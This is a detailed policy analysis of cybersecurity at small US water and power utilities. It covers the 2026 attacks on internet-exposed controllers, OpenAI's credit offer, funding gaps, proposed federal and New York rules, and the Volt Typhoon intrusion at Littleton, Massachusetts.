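Clayton County fits the national pattern in timing and effects, but it had not published the technical details that would show whether its case was connected to the others. CISA said the attackers were targeting water organizations of all sizes, and Clayton County's utility is larger than the tiny ones with one or two employees. So is Columbus Water Works, which serves more than 260,000 people in western Georgia and reported a breach that did not affect its service.

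Exposure to the internet probably mattered more than size. Cobb County, also near Atlanta, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it had no publicly exposed equipment and had seen no threats in its operational technology. One utility's statement is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the federal agencies' account of how the intruders got in.

### How serious the disruption was

In August, CISA said none of the attacks had caused significant disruption, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). That seems hard to reconcile with the FBI and EPA's 30 July notice, which reported flooding and lost pressure, or with CISA's own alert about boil-water notices that day.

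The statements are compatible if CISA meant disruption on a regional or national scale. Most of the utilities that gave details kept supplying water. New Jersey had two incidents in which operators could not monitor or control equipment remotely, but staff ran it by hand and customers noticed nothing. In Coweta County, Georgia, the water authority lost contact with its PLCs and shut down its automated system as a precaution, according to WSB-TV. There were no confirmed reports of widespread contamination.

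The disruption was real for people who lost water and for crews who had to drive from one pumping station to the next. SecureWorld understates the attacks when it calls them largely "reconnaissance-and-access attempts". Changing a controller's address and password is sabotage, even if a full water tower and a quick repair keep customers supplied. The FBI and EPA did not say how many utilities had flooding or lost pressure. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior official in the FBI's cyber division, said on 3 August that there had been disruption in "a very small number of cases".

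### Who was responsible

The US government had not publicly blamed anyone by 27 August, though its intelligence agencies suspected Iran within days of the attacks. Several officials said the agencies considered Iran the likely culprit in Minnesota but had not reached a definite conclusion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Metro Atlanta water system hit by cyberattack possibly linked to Iran* (2026) quotes a bulletin from a trade group for Georgia's water industry. The group told members that federal agencies had traced several disruptions in the state to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Neither federal nor state officials would confirm this.

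The evidence against Iran is mainly circumstantial. The United States and Israel had been at war with Iran since 28 February. In *What we know about the cyberattacks on water systems in 7 states*, Landers and Hudgins interviewed Kaiser, who gave three reasons for suspecting Iran. Federal agencies had just warned that Iranian hackers were targeting the same kind of equipment, the intruders appeared to want disruption rather than money, and Iran had attacked such devices before. In the best-known earlier case, CyberAv3ngers, a group the US government links to the IRGC, broke into a controller at a water facility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in 2023.

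These are good reasons to treat Iran as the leading suspect, but weaker grounds for blaming it for every incident, because the method was easy enough for many other hackers to copy. Minnesota officials called the attacks in their state coordinated but said it was unclear whether one actor had carried out all of them.

In August, a group calling itself APT Iran claimed credit for the Minnesota attacks and said it was working with CyberAv3ngers, according to research by the security firm Check Point, cited in Cybersecurity Dive. The two may be the same group, since the FBI and CISA list "APT Iran" as another name for CyberAv3ngers. That could explain why CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* attributes the claim to CyberAv3ngers, while McLaughlin reported on 12 August that CyberAv3ngers had not claimed credit.

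The claim adds little to the case. CSIS notes that Iranian hackers publicize their attacks to increase the impact, even if that means exaggerating. APT Iran also said it had access to power grids and telecommunications systems.

American politicians also disagreed about the cause. President Trump dismissed the idea that Iran was involved and blamed Minnesota's government for incompetence, while the state's governor, Tim Walz, blamed Iran, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026). Poor security may well have let the intruders in, but incompetence in Minnesota's government cannot explain similar attacks in Michigan, Georgia and New Jersey.

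### OpenAI's offer of up to $1 million

OpenAI offered Michigan $1 million in credits, plus technical assistance, within about two weeks of the attacks. The offer appears in samsearch's *OpenAI provides $1M cybersecurity support to Michigan's water infrastructure*, a summary of press reports that include a Detroit Free Press article of 7 August. A spokesperson for Michigan's technology department confirmed that the state had received the offer. The summary does not report that Michigan accepted it or used any credits.

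In its September announcement, OpenAI described the offer as up to $1 million in API credits, Daybreak access and technical assistance for "affected states and utilities". It is unclear whether that limit applied to each state or to all of them together. OpenAI wrote that teams had used the support to review code and system configurations, check the findings, develop patches and confirm the fixes while water systems kept running.

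OpenAI did not name any of these teams or say how many there were, what they found or how much credit they used. No utility is known to have confirmed the account. Utilities may have had good reasons to keep quiet, since the FBI was still investigating and public details of a weakness can help future intruders. But without a named utility or a description of the repairs, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's models helped secure the controllers the intruders attacked or found problems in other software.

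The word "patches" is also ambiguous. Normally only the manufacturer can rewrite the built-in software of a Rockwell controller, but a utility can change the program that determines when the controller starts a pump, or the settings on the controller and its modem. An AI model could reasonably help with either.

### Whether AI review would have prevented the attacks

AI code review would probably have prevented few of the July attacks, and configuration review would have helped only if somebody had acted on the results. Utilities can take the measures that federal agencies recommended in their notices of 30 July without finding any new flaws. The agencies told utilities to disconnect PLCs from the public internet, set strong passwords and allow connections only from known computers. They also recommended turning the controller's switch to "run", which blocks changes to its program.

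Code review fits these attacks less well, because the intruders seem to have used the controllers' ordinary functions. Cybersecurity Dive mentions one possible exception, a flaw in Rockwell's programming software that could let an attacker alter a controller with an unauthorized tool. But the FBI and EPA did not connect it to the July attacks. The flaw had already been catalogued in 2021, so nobody needed AI to discover it.

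Configuration review is more promising. A model that examined the settings of a modem and a PLC could detect that the PLC had no password and accepted connections from anywhere. However, someone would first have to give it those settings, and CISA warned that operators, vendors and contractors had installed modems that might not appear in a utility's records or routine scans. An AI tool that reviewed only documented equipment would miss any unrecorded modems. Search services such as Shodan and Censys can already find many exposed devices from the outside, and eSecurity Planet suggests that utilities use these services.

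Owners often fail to act on correct warnings. Saman Zonouz, a security researcher at Georgia Tech, and his colleagues found more than 7,000 PLCs that anyone could reach over the internet, at sites including water plants, hospitals and airports. They alerted the owners, and 30% took the devices offline, according to WABE. Most of the devices apparently stayed exposed, even though the researchers had already found them, which is the part of the job that AI would make easier.

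Gus Serino, a control-systems consultant and former water engineer, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that fixing these systems takes fairly little effort and money and would remove most of the easy targets. But someone still has to find the modem, arrange another way for staff to reach the site and make sure the pump works afterwards.

AI could be more useful to the contractors who set up equipment for many utilities. The FBI and EPA noticed that outside companies had provided similar network setups to several victims, which may have let the intruders repeat a successful attack. A contractor could use a model to check all its customers' settings for the same mistake and then correct them together.

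AI models could also help after an attack. The FBI and EPA advise utilities to check the program running on each PLC, partly by eye, against a known good copy. For a utility with dozens of sites, AI could speed up that comparison and explain what a suspicious change would do to the equipment. But it would need a trustworthy copy, and a utility that has one can often restore it, as Braham did.

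## Small water utilities: staff, money and rules

Braham, the Minnesota city whose treatment plant stopped in July, has about 1,700 people. Most American water utilities are small like this, and few of them employ anyone to protect their computers. Federal law does little to change this, because its main cybersecurity requirements apply only to systems that serve more than 3,300 people.

The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, which supply the same homes all year. Totals of around 150,000 also include schools, campgrounds and other places with their own supply. Nicole Tisdale told a House subcommittee in May that more than 81% of community systems serve fewer than 3,300 people and more than 91% serve fewer than 10,000 (*Written Testimony of Nicole Tisdale*, 2026). Those shares equal about 40,500 and 45,500 systems.

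*The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) gives a higher figure of 45,000 systems serving 3,300 people or fewer, but that cutoff may be wrong. The paper also lists about 450 large and 4,500 medium-sized systems, and subtracting those from 50,000 leaves about 45,000.

About 5,000 larger systems serve most of the population, so a program meant to protect as many people as possible would start with them. OpenAI described its program as meant for the utilities with the least help, which would mean starting with the other 45,000. But the utilities at its September meeting together served more than half the US population. Even if all 45,000 smaller systems had 3,300 customers each, they would supply fewer than 150 million people, which is less than half. Large utilities must therefore have been well represented at the meeting.

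### One operator and several sites

Tisdale testified that in most rural systems one person does nearly everything, from treating the water to reading meters and taking phone calls, sometimes with a part-time helper. These systems have no IT department, and outside contractors do some of the computer work. They may install a controller, set up remote access and come back only when something breaks. Between visits, it may be nobody's job to check whether the software is current or who else can log in.

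Remote access makes the operator's job manageable. Suppose a town has two wells, a tank and a booster pump, each 15 minutes' drive from the next. Driving the full circuit takes about an hour. Without remote access, an operator who gets a low-pressure alarm at two in the morning has to drive out to learn whether a pipe has burst or a sensor has failed. With a cellular modem at each site, the operator can read the tank level on a phone and start a pump from home, and the contractor can correct a setting without billing for a visit. The modems also save the town from having to lay a cable.

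A secure gateway would cost more, and somebody would have to configure it, update it and remove the accounts of people who leave. An unprotected modem works just as well day to day, but an intruder could find it and get in. The American Water Works Association (AWWA), which represents utilities, acknowledged in *Is your utility vulnerable to cyberattacks?* (2025) that remote access had made utilities both more efficient and more vulnerable.

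Staffing will probably get harder. Tisdale reports that 57% of rural water operators plan to retire within ten years and nearly a third within five, though the size of the survey is unclear. A retiring operator may also be the only person who knows where a contractor installed a modem.

### What a security analyst costs each customer

For illustration, a security analyst might cost $120,000 a year in salary and benefits. A different figure would not change the ratio between small and large utilities. Round-the-clock cover takes about five analysts, because a week has 168 hours and people need time off. A connection links one customer, usually a household, to the water main, so a utility with 1,000 connections supplies perhaps 2,500 people.

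| Connections sharing the cost | One analyst, per connection per year | Five analysts, per connection per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $120 | $600 |
| 50,000 (50 utilities with 1,000 each) | $2.40 | $12 |
| 300,000 | $0.40 | $2 |

Hiring one analyst would add $10 to every monthly bill at the small utility and about three cents at the large one. Even a utility willing to pay might struggle to find someone. Rural cybersecurity jobs take roughly 70% longer to fill than other IT jobs, according to Tisdale.

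The disadvantage is smaller for software. By Tisdale's figures, a small community pays three to five times as much per person for security tools as a large one, compared with 300 times as much for the analyst in this example. The gap is narrower because a supplier can sell a small license, while a utility cannot easily hire an analyst for a small fraction of their time. Subsidized tools therefore address the smaller problem, unless they can do much of the analyst's work. Many utilities could also share one specialist, as the middle row of the table shows.

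Security also has to compete with pipes and treatment for money. *Broke and On Their Own* (Walton, 2026) reports that the country's worst drinking water problems, including contamination, pipe breaks and low pressure, are generally in systems serving a few dozen to a few thousand people. These systems often charge high rates already. AWWA (2026) puts the critical needs of drinking water utilities as a whole at $2.1 trillion to $2.4 trillion over 25 years and describes cybersecurity as a growing part of the cost.

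### Federal money that small utilities struggle to get

Existing federal programs fit small utilities badly. Tisdale helped create the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program while working at the White House, but told Congress that it falls short for rural water. A utility has to put up matching money, spend first and wait for reimbursement, and it may not have the cash. It also competes with schools, health services and transportation, and places with professional grant writers have an advantage. The EPA's State Revolving Funds are a larger source of money for water systems, but according to Tisdale they offer loans of up to 40 years rather than grants. Loans that long are less suitable for cybersecurity tools such as firewalls than for water mains.

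The EPA has also awarded $11.75 million in grants to ten projects that protect midsize and large drinking water systems against cyberattacks and extreme weather. By comparison, Tisdale puts the annual budget of the Department of Energy's cybersecurity office at roughly $200 million, while several agencies share responsibility for water.

OpenAI's credits avoid some of these problems, since the company has not announced any matching requirement. But a utility still has to apply, and an operator who also reads the meters may not have time.

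### How common basic weaknesses are

The best available figures on water utilities' security are weak evidence about the smallest ones.

Kramer and colleagues write that about 80% of US water systems lack "even basic cyber hygiene", meaning routine precautions such as changing factory passwords. They link to a press release by Senator Catherine Cortez Masto. *Rounds, Cortez Masto Introduce Bills to Enhance Cyber Resources*, from the office of Mike Rounds, a co-sponsor of one of the bills it promotes, also puts the share of systems with basic protection at only 20%. It is unclear who surveyed the systems, which ones they chose or when. The claim may be roughly right, but it comes from politicians seeking money for the problem and should not be treated as a measurement.

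EPA inspections provide better evidence. In October 2025, AWWA reported that the EPA had found critical vulnerabilities in 55% of the 160 utilities inspected in the previous year, or 88 utilities. The sample covers about 0.3% of the country's community water systems, and it is unclear how the EPA selected them. The sample left out the smallest utilities if the EPA concentrated on those covered by the federal risk-assessment law, and the national rate could be lower than 55% if it picked utilities it was already worried about.

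The EPA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, reported in November 2024 that 97 drinking water systems had critical or high-risk vulnerabilities. MeriTalk's *Senate Bill Aims to Boost Water System Cyber Protections* notes that these systems serve more than 26 million people. That is an average of nearly 270,000 people per system, so the finding mainly concerns large utilities. It casts doubt on the idea that larger systems are safer, but it doesn't show how well a town of 2,000 is protected.

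The July attacks are more direct evidence of what small utilities had left undone, though they do not show how common these gaps are nationally either. Michael Garcia, a former policy official at CISA, told Willson (2026), in *'Frightening' cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations*, that the missing protections were basic controls that specialists had known about "for, honestly, decades."

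### What federal law requires

The Safe Drinking Water Act requires community water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to computers and automated controls, and to write an emergency response plan that covers cybersecurity. They must review both at least every five years and certify to the EPA that they have done so. Kramer and colleagues add that the EPA can order utilities to fix critical cybersecurity flaws in an emergency.

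The EPA lacks clear authority to set general security standards, such as a ban on default passwords. A utility could in principle list an exposed controller in its assessment, send in the certificate and leave the controller online.

If Tisdale's percentages are right, about 40,500 community systems fall below the 3,300-person threshold, and only about 9,500 have these duties. Braham appears to be exempt. Wastewater plants of any size have no equivalent federal duty to assess their risks.

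Most of the small water utilities OpenAI wants to help therefore face no federal deadline that would push them to apply to its program. A utility that did apply could still ignore what the tools found.

### The 2023 memo

In 2023 the EPA tried to get around the law's limits with a memo that interpreted existing regulations as already covering cybersecurity. States would check a utility's digital controls during sanitary surveys, the periodic inspections of wells, pumps and treatment equipment. Because these surveys include small systems, the memo would have covered utilities serving far fewer than 3,300 people.

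Republican-led states and industry groups sued. They argued that the EPA had no authority for the change and that smaller, underfunded utilities would struggle to meet the standards (Volz, 2026, *Hacks on U.S. Water Supply Follow Years of Warnings and Neglect*). The EPA withdrew the memo that October. The water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, disclosed the Iranian break-in there a little over a month later.

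The legal argument was serious, and even supporters of regulation now want Congress to give the EPA explicit powers. Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar said their 2026 bill would fill the gap the episode had exposed, according to a release carried by Water Online (2026).

How much a security standard costs a small utility depends on what it requires. Replacing a factory password takes a few minutes and costs almost nothing. A gateway, a yearly assessment or continuous monitoring costs much more, and a utility with 1,000 connections has few customers to share the expense. Small utilities also lack people to do the paperwork. In Water Finance & Management's *NRWA applauds bipartisan emergency preparedness, cyber bills*, Matt Holmes, who heads the National Rural Water Association, describes utilities that lack the technical, financial and managerial resources to defend themselves. Tisdale,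 who wants far more federal help, warns that mandates without assistance push risk onto the communities least able to bear it.

Officials who supported the memo considered its steps modest but necessary, because many towns lacked even basic protection. They could also argue that weak security hurts customers, since utilities pass on the cost of repairs and any ransom, and households may have to boil their water in the meantime. The opponents were right that the smallest utilities could not afford a full security program, but that was a better reason to require a few cheap measures than to require none.

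The inspections also required staff, a problem neither side could solve by going to court. At the May 2026 hearing, Gabe Amo, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, noted that the EPA was understaffed for its role in water cybersecurity, according to Water Online's *House Subcommittee Holds Hearing On Water Sector Cybersecurity* (2026).

### The Klobuchar and Schiff bill

The *Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* would give the EPA the authority it lacked in 2023. The agency would write baseline cybersecurity standards for all public water systems, including those serving fewer than 3,300 people. It could set different standards for groups of systems based on their capacity and risk. Formal risk assessments and emergency plans would remain compulsory only for systems serving more than 3,300 people.

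The bill would also require larger utilities to submit the cybersecurity parts of their assessments for review. They now certify only that the documents exist. A reviewer could reject parts that were incomplete or fell short of the standards. The EPA would handle enforcement by default, but a state with enough expertise could take over. Inspectors would visit a representative sample of systems each year, so most utilities would go a long time between visits.

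The Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026 would authorize $300 million a year for drinking water from 2027 to 2032 and direct states to give priority to the systems with the greatest need. In its *Summary of Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (2026), Schiff's office lists another $300 million a year for wastewater and argues that the bill is therefore "not an unfunded mandate". The wastewater requirements would apply only to plants that serve more than 10,000 people and have a design flow of at least a million gallons.

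An authorization only permits the spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate budget bill. If it did, the drinking water share would average $6,000 a year for each of the 50,000 community systems. That is too little to hire anyone, but it could pay for a gateway or a contractor's visit. Twenty utilities could pool their shares to employ one analyst at the cost assumed above. The summary says the money would go through the State Revolving Funds, so small utilities would need to know whether they were getting a grant or a loan.

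The two funds would total $3.6 billion over six years, compared with OpenAI's $1 billion over six months in credits for water, power, banks and everyone else. The federal money could pay for equipment, but it would arrive much later. The bill sets no deadline for the EPA to finish the baseline standards, and the agency would first have to consult utilities, states and an advisory committee.

Schiff and Klobuchar introduced the bill on 7 August, and the Senate referred it to the Environment and Public Works Committee. The committee's Republican chair, Shelley Moore Capito, called the July attacks "frightening" but told Willson that utilities needed more resources. Schiff's spokesperson said the senator might try to add the bill to a larger package by the end of the year. On 4 December, Representatives James Walkinshaw, Doris Matsui and Jim Costa introduced a House version, according to Targeted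 News Service. No committee is known to have voted on either bill. Both bills will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the House version is probably groundwork for the next Congress.

### The industry's plan for a standards body

AWWA instead supports a bill to create a Water Risk and Resilience Organization, an independent body that would develop minimum cybersecurity requirements under EPA oversight. The electricity industry already has a similar arrangement. According to LegisTrack's *To establish a Water Risk and Resilience Organization*, the EPA would certify the organization, which would then have the exclusive power to propose and implement cybersecurity rules for the systems it covered.

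The advantage is that people who run water systems would decide what is practical, and utilities might be less likely to sue over rules they helped write. The risk is that utilities would choose rules that are comfortable for them. The Schiff and Klobuchar bill also gives utilities a say through its advisory committee but leaves the final decision to the EPA.

The organization's rules would cover only systems that serve 3,300 people or more. This would spare small utilities costs they may not be able to afford, but it would leave about four-fifths of community systems without any minimum standard. The industry plan would therefore do little for the utilities that OpenAI uses to justify its program.

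Representative Rick Crawford introduced the bill, *H.R. 2594* (2025), in April 2025. It was still in committee in August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2594 (119th)*. After the July attacks, AWWA asked Congress to advance the bill, but it too will expire in January unless both chambers pass it.

AWWA's letter also supported two measures that offer help without new mandates:

- The Cybersecurity for Rural Water Systems Act would pay for "circuit riders", specialists who travel from one small utility to the next. It authorizes $10 million a year through 2028, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Review S 2388 Introduced* (2025). At $120,000 each, that would employ about 83 people, or one for every 490 systems below the 3,300 line. Congress took no action on an almost identical bill from 2023.
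- The Senate's water resources bill would let utilities use an existing resilience program for cybersecurity, with $25 million a year for the program. It had cleared committee unanimously but had not passed the full Senate when the industry's threat-sharing center published *Senate Committee Advances WRDA 2026 with New Cybersecurity Provisions for Water Systems* (2026) on 23 July.

The proposed FLOWS Act would also authorize $50 million a year for the smallest and poorest rural systems, according to Gila Herald's *Bipartisan Bill Targets Aging Rural Water Systems with Modernization and Cybersecurity Boost*. Utilities would have to compete for the grants, and competition is one of the features Tisdale criticizes in the existing cybersecurity program.

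### New York's rules and grants

New York went further than Congress in March 2026, when it adopted cybersecurity rules for water systems and started a grant program to help pay for compliance. Copeland, Spencer and Ryan (2026), in *New York's New Water Systems and Public Utilities Cybersecurity Regulations*, describe two main tiers for drinking water. Community systems that serve more than 3,300 people must analyze their vulnerabilities every year, run a security program, train their operators and report incidents within 24 hours. Systems that serve more than 50,000 must also monitor their networks and put a qualified person in charge of security. The reporting and training duties already apply, and the rest take effect on 1 January 2027. Most of the new requirements for public sewage plants take effect in March 2027.

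New York started with $2.5 million in grants. Utilities could apply for up to $50,000 for a risk assessment and $100,000 for upgrades, according to GRC Outlook's *New York Introduces Groundbreaking Cybersecurity Rules for Water Infrastructure*. On 3 August, a week after the attacks in other states, Governor Kathy Hochul announced more than $9 million for 153 projects, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Awards $9M to Strengthen Cybersecurity at 153 Water Systems*. Demand or political pressure seems to have increased the budget. The average award is about $59,000, but the South Huntington Water District's $308,500 award is well above the earlier limits, so the state must have relaxed them or combined several projects.

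The recipients include the town of Newcomb, whose project covers 300 people. A drinking water system that small is far below the threshold for New York's rules, so the grants can go to places the rules don't cover. The grants also pay for things OpenAI's credits cannot buy, such as firewalls. The whole round is worth less than 1% of OpenAI's pledge, but each recipient knows what it will get.

Other states may follow. In late September, Illinois lawmakers were working on stronger cybersecurity rules for local water utilities (Shea, 2026, *Illinois bill would strengthen cybersecurity rules for water utilities*).

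One of New York's rules could discourage utilities from using AI tools. A covered drinking water system must report each vulnerability to the state within 48 hours of identifying it and begin or complete repairs within 120 days. Read literally, the rule would require 40 reports after a scan that found 40 flaws, and each flaw would have its own repair deadline. Unlike federal law, the rule gives a utility a reason to act on what it finds, but an operator without time for the repairs might decide not to run the scan.

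## Rural and municipal power providers

Small American power providers are mostly customer-owned cooperatives and city-owned utilities. Like small water utilities, they have few security specialists, and their customers cannot easily pay more. But they are larger on average than small water utilities, and the power industry has had mandatory security standards since the late 2000s. The standards protect the high-voltage network, and many of the smallest utilities own no part of it.

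### Cooperatives and city-owned utilities

An electric cooperative is a private, not-for-profit company owned by its customers. Nearly 900 cooperatives supply more than 42 million people in 48 states, according to *Testimony of Tim Lindahl* (2025). City-owned utilities, which the industry calls public power, serve more than 55 million people in 2,000 towns and cities, according to the American Public Power Association's *Grid Security* (2026). Together they serve about 97 million people, more than a quarter of the US population. Investor-owned companies serve most of the rest.

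Lindahl runs Kenergy, a cooperative in western Kentucky, and was speaking to a House subcommittee on behalf of the National Rural Electric Cooperative Association (NRECA). Both associations wanted Congress to renew a grant program for their members, so their descriptions of need call for more caution than their counts of utilities and customers, which are easy to check. There is no known national count of security staff at these utilities. CyberScoop's *Congress looks to revive critical cyber program for rural electric utilities* cites industry officials who say it is not uncommon for a utility to have one or two IT or cybersecurity employees, "if that". No comparable figure is available for the large investor-owned companies.

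The average cooperative serves about 47,000 people and the average city-owned utility about 27,000, while more than 91% of community water systems serve fewer than 10,000. But power providers vary widely in size. Kenergy serves more than 60,000 homes and businesses, while hundreds of city-owned utilities have fewer than 2,000 customers. At the $120,000 assumed earlier for a security analyst, one analyst would cost $2 a year per customer at Kenergy and $60 at a utility with 2,000 customers. Five analysts, enough for round-the-clock cover, would cost $10 per customer at Kenergy and $300 at the smaller utility. Kenergy could probably afford a small team if its members agreed to pay for it, but the smaller utility could not.

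Investor-owned companies can raise money from shareholders, and the largest spread their costs over millions of customers. A cooperative usually borrows for a large investment, with its board's approval, and repays the debt through members' bills. Lindahl told the subcommittee that one in four households served by cooperatives has an income below $35,000 a year. Distance adds to the cost for cooperatives such as Kenergy, which has more than 7,200 miles of line, or roughly one mile for every eight customers, and substations that are far apart.

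Many cooperatives have an advantage over most small water utilities because they share a supplier large enough to employ specialists. *Testimony of Dr. Nathaniel J. Melby* (2026) describes Dairyland Power Cooperative in Wisconsin, which generates electricity and sells it wholesale to 24 local cooperatives and 27 city-owned utilities, which supply more than 750,000 members and consumers. Melby is Dairyland's chief information officer, a post that a town with 2,000 customers is unlikely to have.

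### Where the mandatory standards stop

Electricity leaves a power plant on high-voltage lines, which can carry it across several states. Near a town, a substation lowers the voltage, and local distribution lines take the power to homes and businesses. The plants and high-voltage lines that keep the wider network stable make up the bulk power system.

In August 2003 a failure in this system spread from Ohio and cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Congress responded with the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which made reliability standards compulsory. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards with industry experts, and a federal regulator approves them or sends them back. NERC and its regional bodies audit companies and can impose large fines. The cybersecurity rules cover areas such as access, training and incident response.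 Owners of the more important systems must check for new security patches at least every 35 days.

The law excludes "facilities used in the local distribution of electric energy", and NERC's standards generally cover only equipment that operates at 100 kilovolts or more. They apply to Dairyland, which has power plants and 3,700 miles of transmission lines. They usually don't cover a town that buys its power wholesale and owns only local lines. States can regulate local distribution, but many leave cooperatives and city-owned utilities largely to their own boards and councils.

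This division makes sense if the aim is to stop failures from spreading. An attack on a small distribution utility would normally black out only that utility's customers. The American Public Power Association uses the same reasoning to oppose parts of a proposed federal rule that would require covered organizations to report cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The association considers such reporting unnecessary for utilities with fewer than 2,000 customers, which it says pose "a negligible risk" to the wider grid.

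That position is compatible with asking for security grants, because a blackout can seriously harm one town without affecting the next. But it weakens a common argument for the grants, which CyberScoop repeats, that underfunded utilities would otherwise make the national grid more vulnerable. The need to protect those utilities' own customers is a stronger argument for the grants.

A small distribution utility may have no federal auditor to check whether it has changed its passwords or patched its firewall, but it can adopt voluntary goals. NRECA started a program in 2023 with 20 security goals for cooperatives, ranging from basic to advanced. More than 400 cooperatives take part, according to Lindahl. That is fewer than half of the total, and participants have not necessarily met the goals.

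Power is still better regulated than water. No federal body enforces general security standards on even the largest water utility, while a small power provider outside NERC's rules at least buys its electricity from companies that have to follow them. Electric utilities have also long had to report serious disturbances to the Department of Energy. About 200 organizations, together serving more than 85% of US electricity customers, belong to a program that lends experts to members after a serious cyberattack. But the difference between the two sectors is greatest among large utilities. A town that only distributes power is in much the same legal position as a small water utility such as Braham's.

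This makes the wording of OpenAI's priority list a little odd. "Electric grid operators" usually means the organizations that run high-voltage networks, and these organizations already have mandatory standards and specialist staff. OpenAI's emphasis on defenders with few resources suggests that it also had in mind small distribution utilities, which fit its argument about need much better.

### How the FBI found the intrusion at Littleton

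The Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a single public utility in Massachusetts, supply water to Littleton and electricity to both Littleton and neighboring Boxborough. Littleton has about 10,000 residents. The utility owns no power plants and is not part of the bulk power system.

On the Friday before Thanksgiving 2023, Nick Lawler, the general manager of Littleton's utility, got a call from a man or woman claiming to be an FBI agent. The caller said Chinese hackers had broken into about 200 critical infrastructure organizations, including Littleton, and asked Lawler to click a link sent to a personal email address. Lawler suspected a scam and called the local FBI office, but he still wasn't convinced. Agents from the FBI and CISA arrived at the utility on Monday morning. Lawler later gave this account to the American Public Power Association.

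The FBI attributed the break-in to Volt Typhoon, a group the US government links to China. Federal agencies believe the group gains access to American infrastructure so it can disrupt services during a conflict. China denies this. Tim Haugh, a former head of the NSA, said in CBS News' *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing* that access to a place like Littleton had no economic or intelligence value and would be useful only in a crisis, when trouble at home could distract the United States. If Haugh is right, a foreign government considers some local utilities worth attacking even though they are exempted because they matter little to the grid.

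Littleton had started installing network sensors made by Dragos a month or two before the call, with federal money that came through the association. The sensors record which devices communicate with one another. They helped the utility confirm how far the hackers had gone, but neither Lawler nor Dragos says they raised the alarm. The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility's systems for 10 months* instead reports that the assistant general manager took the FBI's call and that the utility turned to Dragos only afterwards. Lawler's account of the call is more reliable because it is first-hand, and Dragos agrees with him that installation had already begun.

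### How long the hackers stayed and what they took

The hackers got in through a firewall, the device that filters traffic between an organization's network and the internet. A patch was available, but the outside company that managed the utility's security had not finished installing it. The hackers then stole login details and posed as a legitimate employee. They installed no malicious software, according to CBS News, so ordinary security tools had less to detect.

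The utility's network was also "flat", with so few internal barriers that someone with an administrator's login could reach all of it. Dragos found that the hackers had moved between computers using Windows file sharing and remote desktop, a tool for operating one computer from another. Both are normal on an office network, but some of the hackers' activity was close to the utility's OT.

Dragos told SecurityWeek that the hackers had been in the network for more than 300 days, since February 2023 (*China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days*). Even if they arrived on 1 February, the FBI called after about 290 days. The higher figure probably includes time after discovery, because Lawler agreed to federal investigators' request to keep watching the hackers, which left the network exposed for about another month.

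Dragos has not published a list of what the hackers took. It saw them collecting data on OT systems and, according to The Record, found evidence that data had left the network. Dragos says the hackers "were aiming to exfiltrate" operating procedures and grid layout data, which would help them decide where to attack later. The stolen information did not include sensitive customer data.

The hackers did not gain control of pumps or electrical equipment, but the reason is disputed. MITRE's *Dark Reading*, a summary of a trade-press article, credits barriers between the utility's office and OT networks. That is hard to reconcile with Lawler's description of a flat network, and Dragos lists mixed office and OT traffic among the utility's problems before the sensors arrived. The networks may have been partly separated. The hackers may also not have wanted to disrupt the equipment yet, because doing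 so in peacetime would have revealed them.

### What a utility of Littleton's size could do

Littleton could have prevented or limited much of this with routine work. It could have asked its contractor for proof that the firewall was up to date, changed important passwords regularly and separated its office computers from its OT. These measures require somebody who knows enough to ask the contractor the right questions, but they don't require knowledge of Chinese hacking methods.

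Detecting the hackers without help would have been much harder because they used real accounts and ordinary Windows functions. The FBI knew about them only because it was investigating a campaign with many victims, and a utility with one or two IT employees has little chance of doing that kind of work.

Littleton also relied on CISA's help to rebuild its network from scratch so that an intruder in one part could not easily reach the others. Lawler told the American Public Power Association that a small utility does not employ people who can build such a network. CISA later tested the new defenses for free with a vulnerability scan and a penetration test, in which specialists try to break in.

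That sort of free help is becoming scarcer. *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* (Geller, 2026) reported on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI made its pledge, that the agency was ending six services. Tatyana Bolton, who heads an industry group for OT security, blamed severe budget cuts. It is unclear whether the two tests Littleton used are among the six.

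The sensors came from a larger federal effort. According to Dragos, the American Public Power Association's cybersecurity programs had awarded more than $14 million to 32 utilities by early 2025, an average of about $440,000 each. Dragos sells the sensors and wrote its case study to promote them, but Lawler's account supports the claim that they were useful. The bigger problem is that the awards reached fewer than 2% of the country's 2,000 public power systems.

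### The $250 million federal program

Congress created the Rural and Municipal Utility Cybersecurity Program in 2021 and gave it $250 million over five years. It covers cooperatives, city-owned utilities and small investor-owned companies. An equal split among the roughly 2,900 cooperatives and city-owned utilities would give each about $17,000 a year. That would not pay for an analyst, so the Department of Energy has spent the money on competitions, training and projects that many utilities can share.

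The Department of Energy began with a prize competition in August 2023. Up to 55 utilities could each win as much as $200,000 in cash and technical help, from a total of about $9 million. The department also trained more than 600 people in three-day courses on industrial equipment. In November 2023 it invited applications for another $70 million in grants, with a deadline in January 2024.

The Department then announced $80 million in awards that would support more than 400 cooperatives, apparently in October 2024, based on an NRECA statement about its own award from the program. But NRECA said then that it had been "selected to negotiate" its contracts, and a utility cannot spend money that is still under negotiation.

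In January 2026, two years after applications closed, Melby told Congress that much of the $80 million had not reached the winners. Dairyland was still waiting for $3.5 million to improve security at 20 of its local cooperatives. Melby also said that about $160 million remained in the program. That figure matches the original $250 million minus the $80 million in awards and the prize money, so it seems to count only money the Department had not yet awarded. After more than four years, the Department had promised roughly $90 million and paid out less than that, though there is no known public total of the payments.

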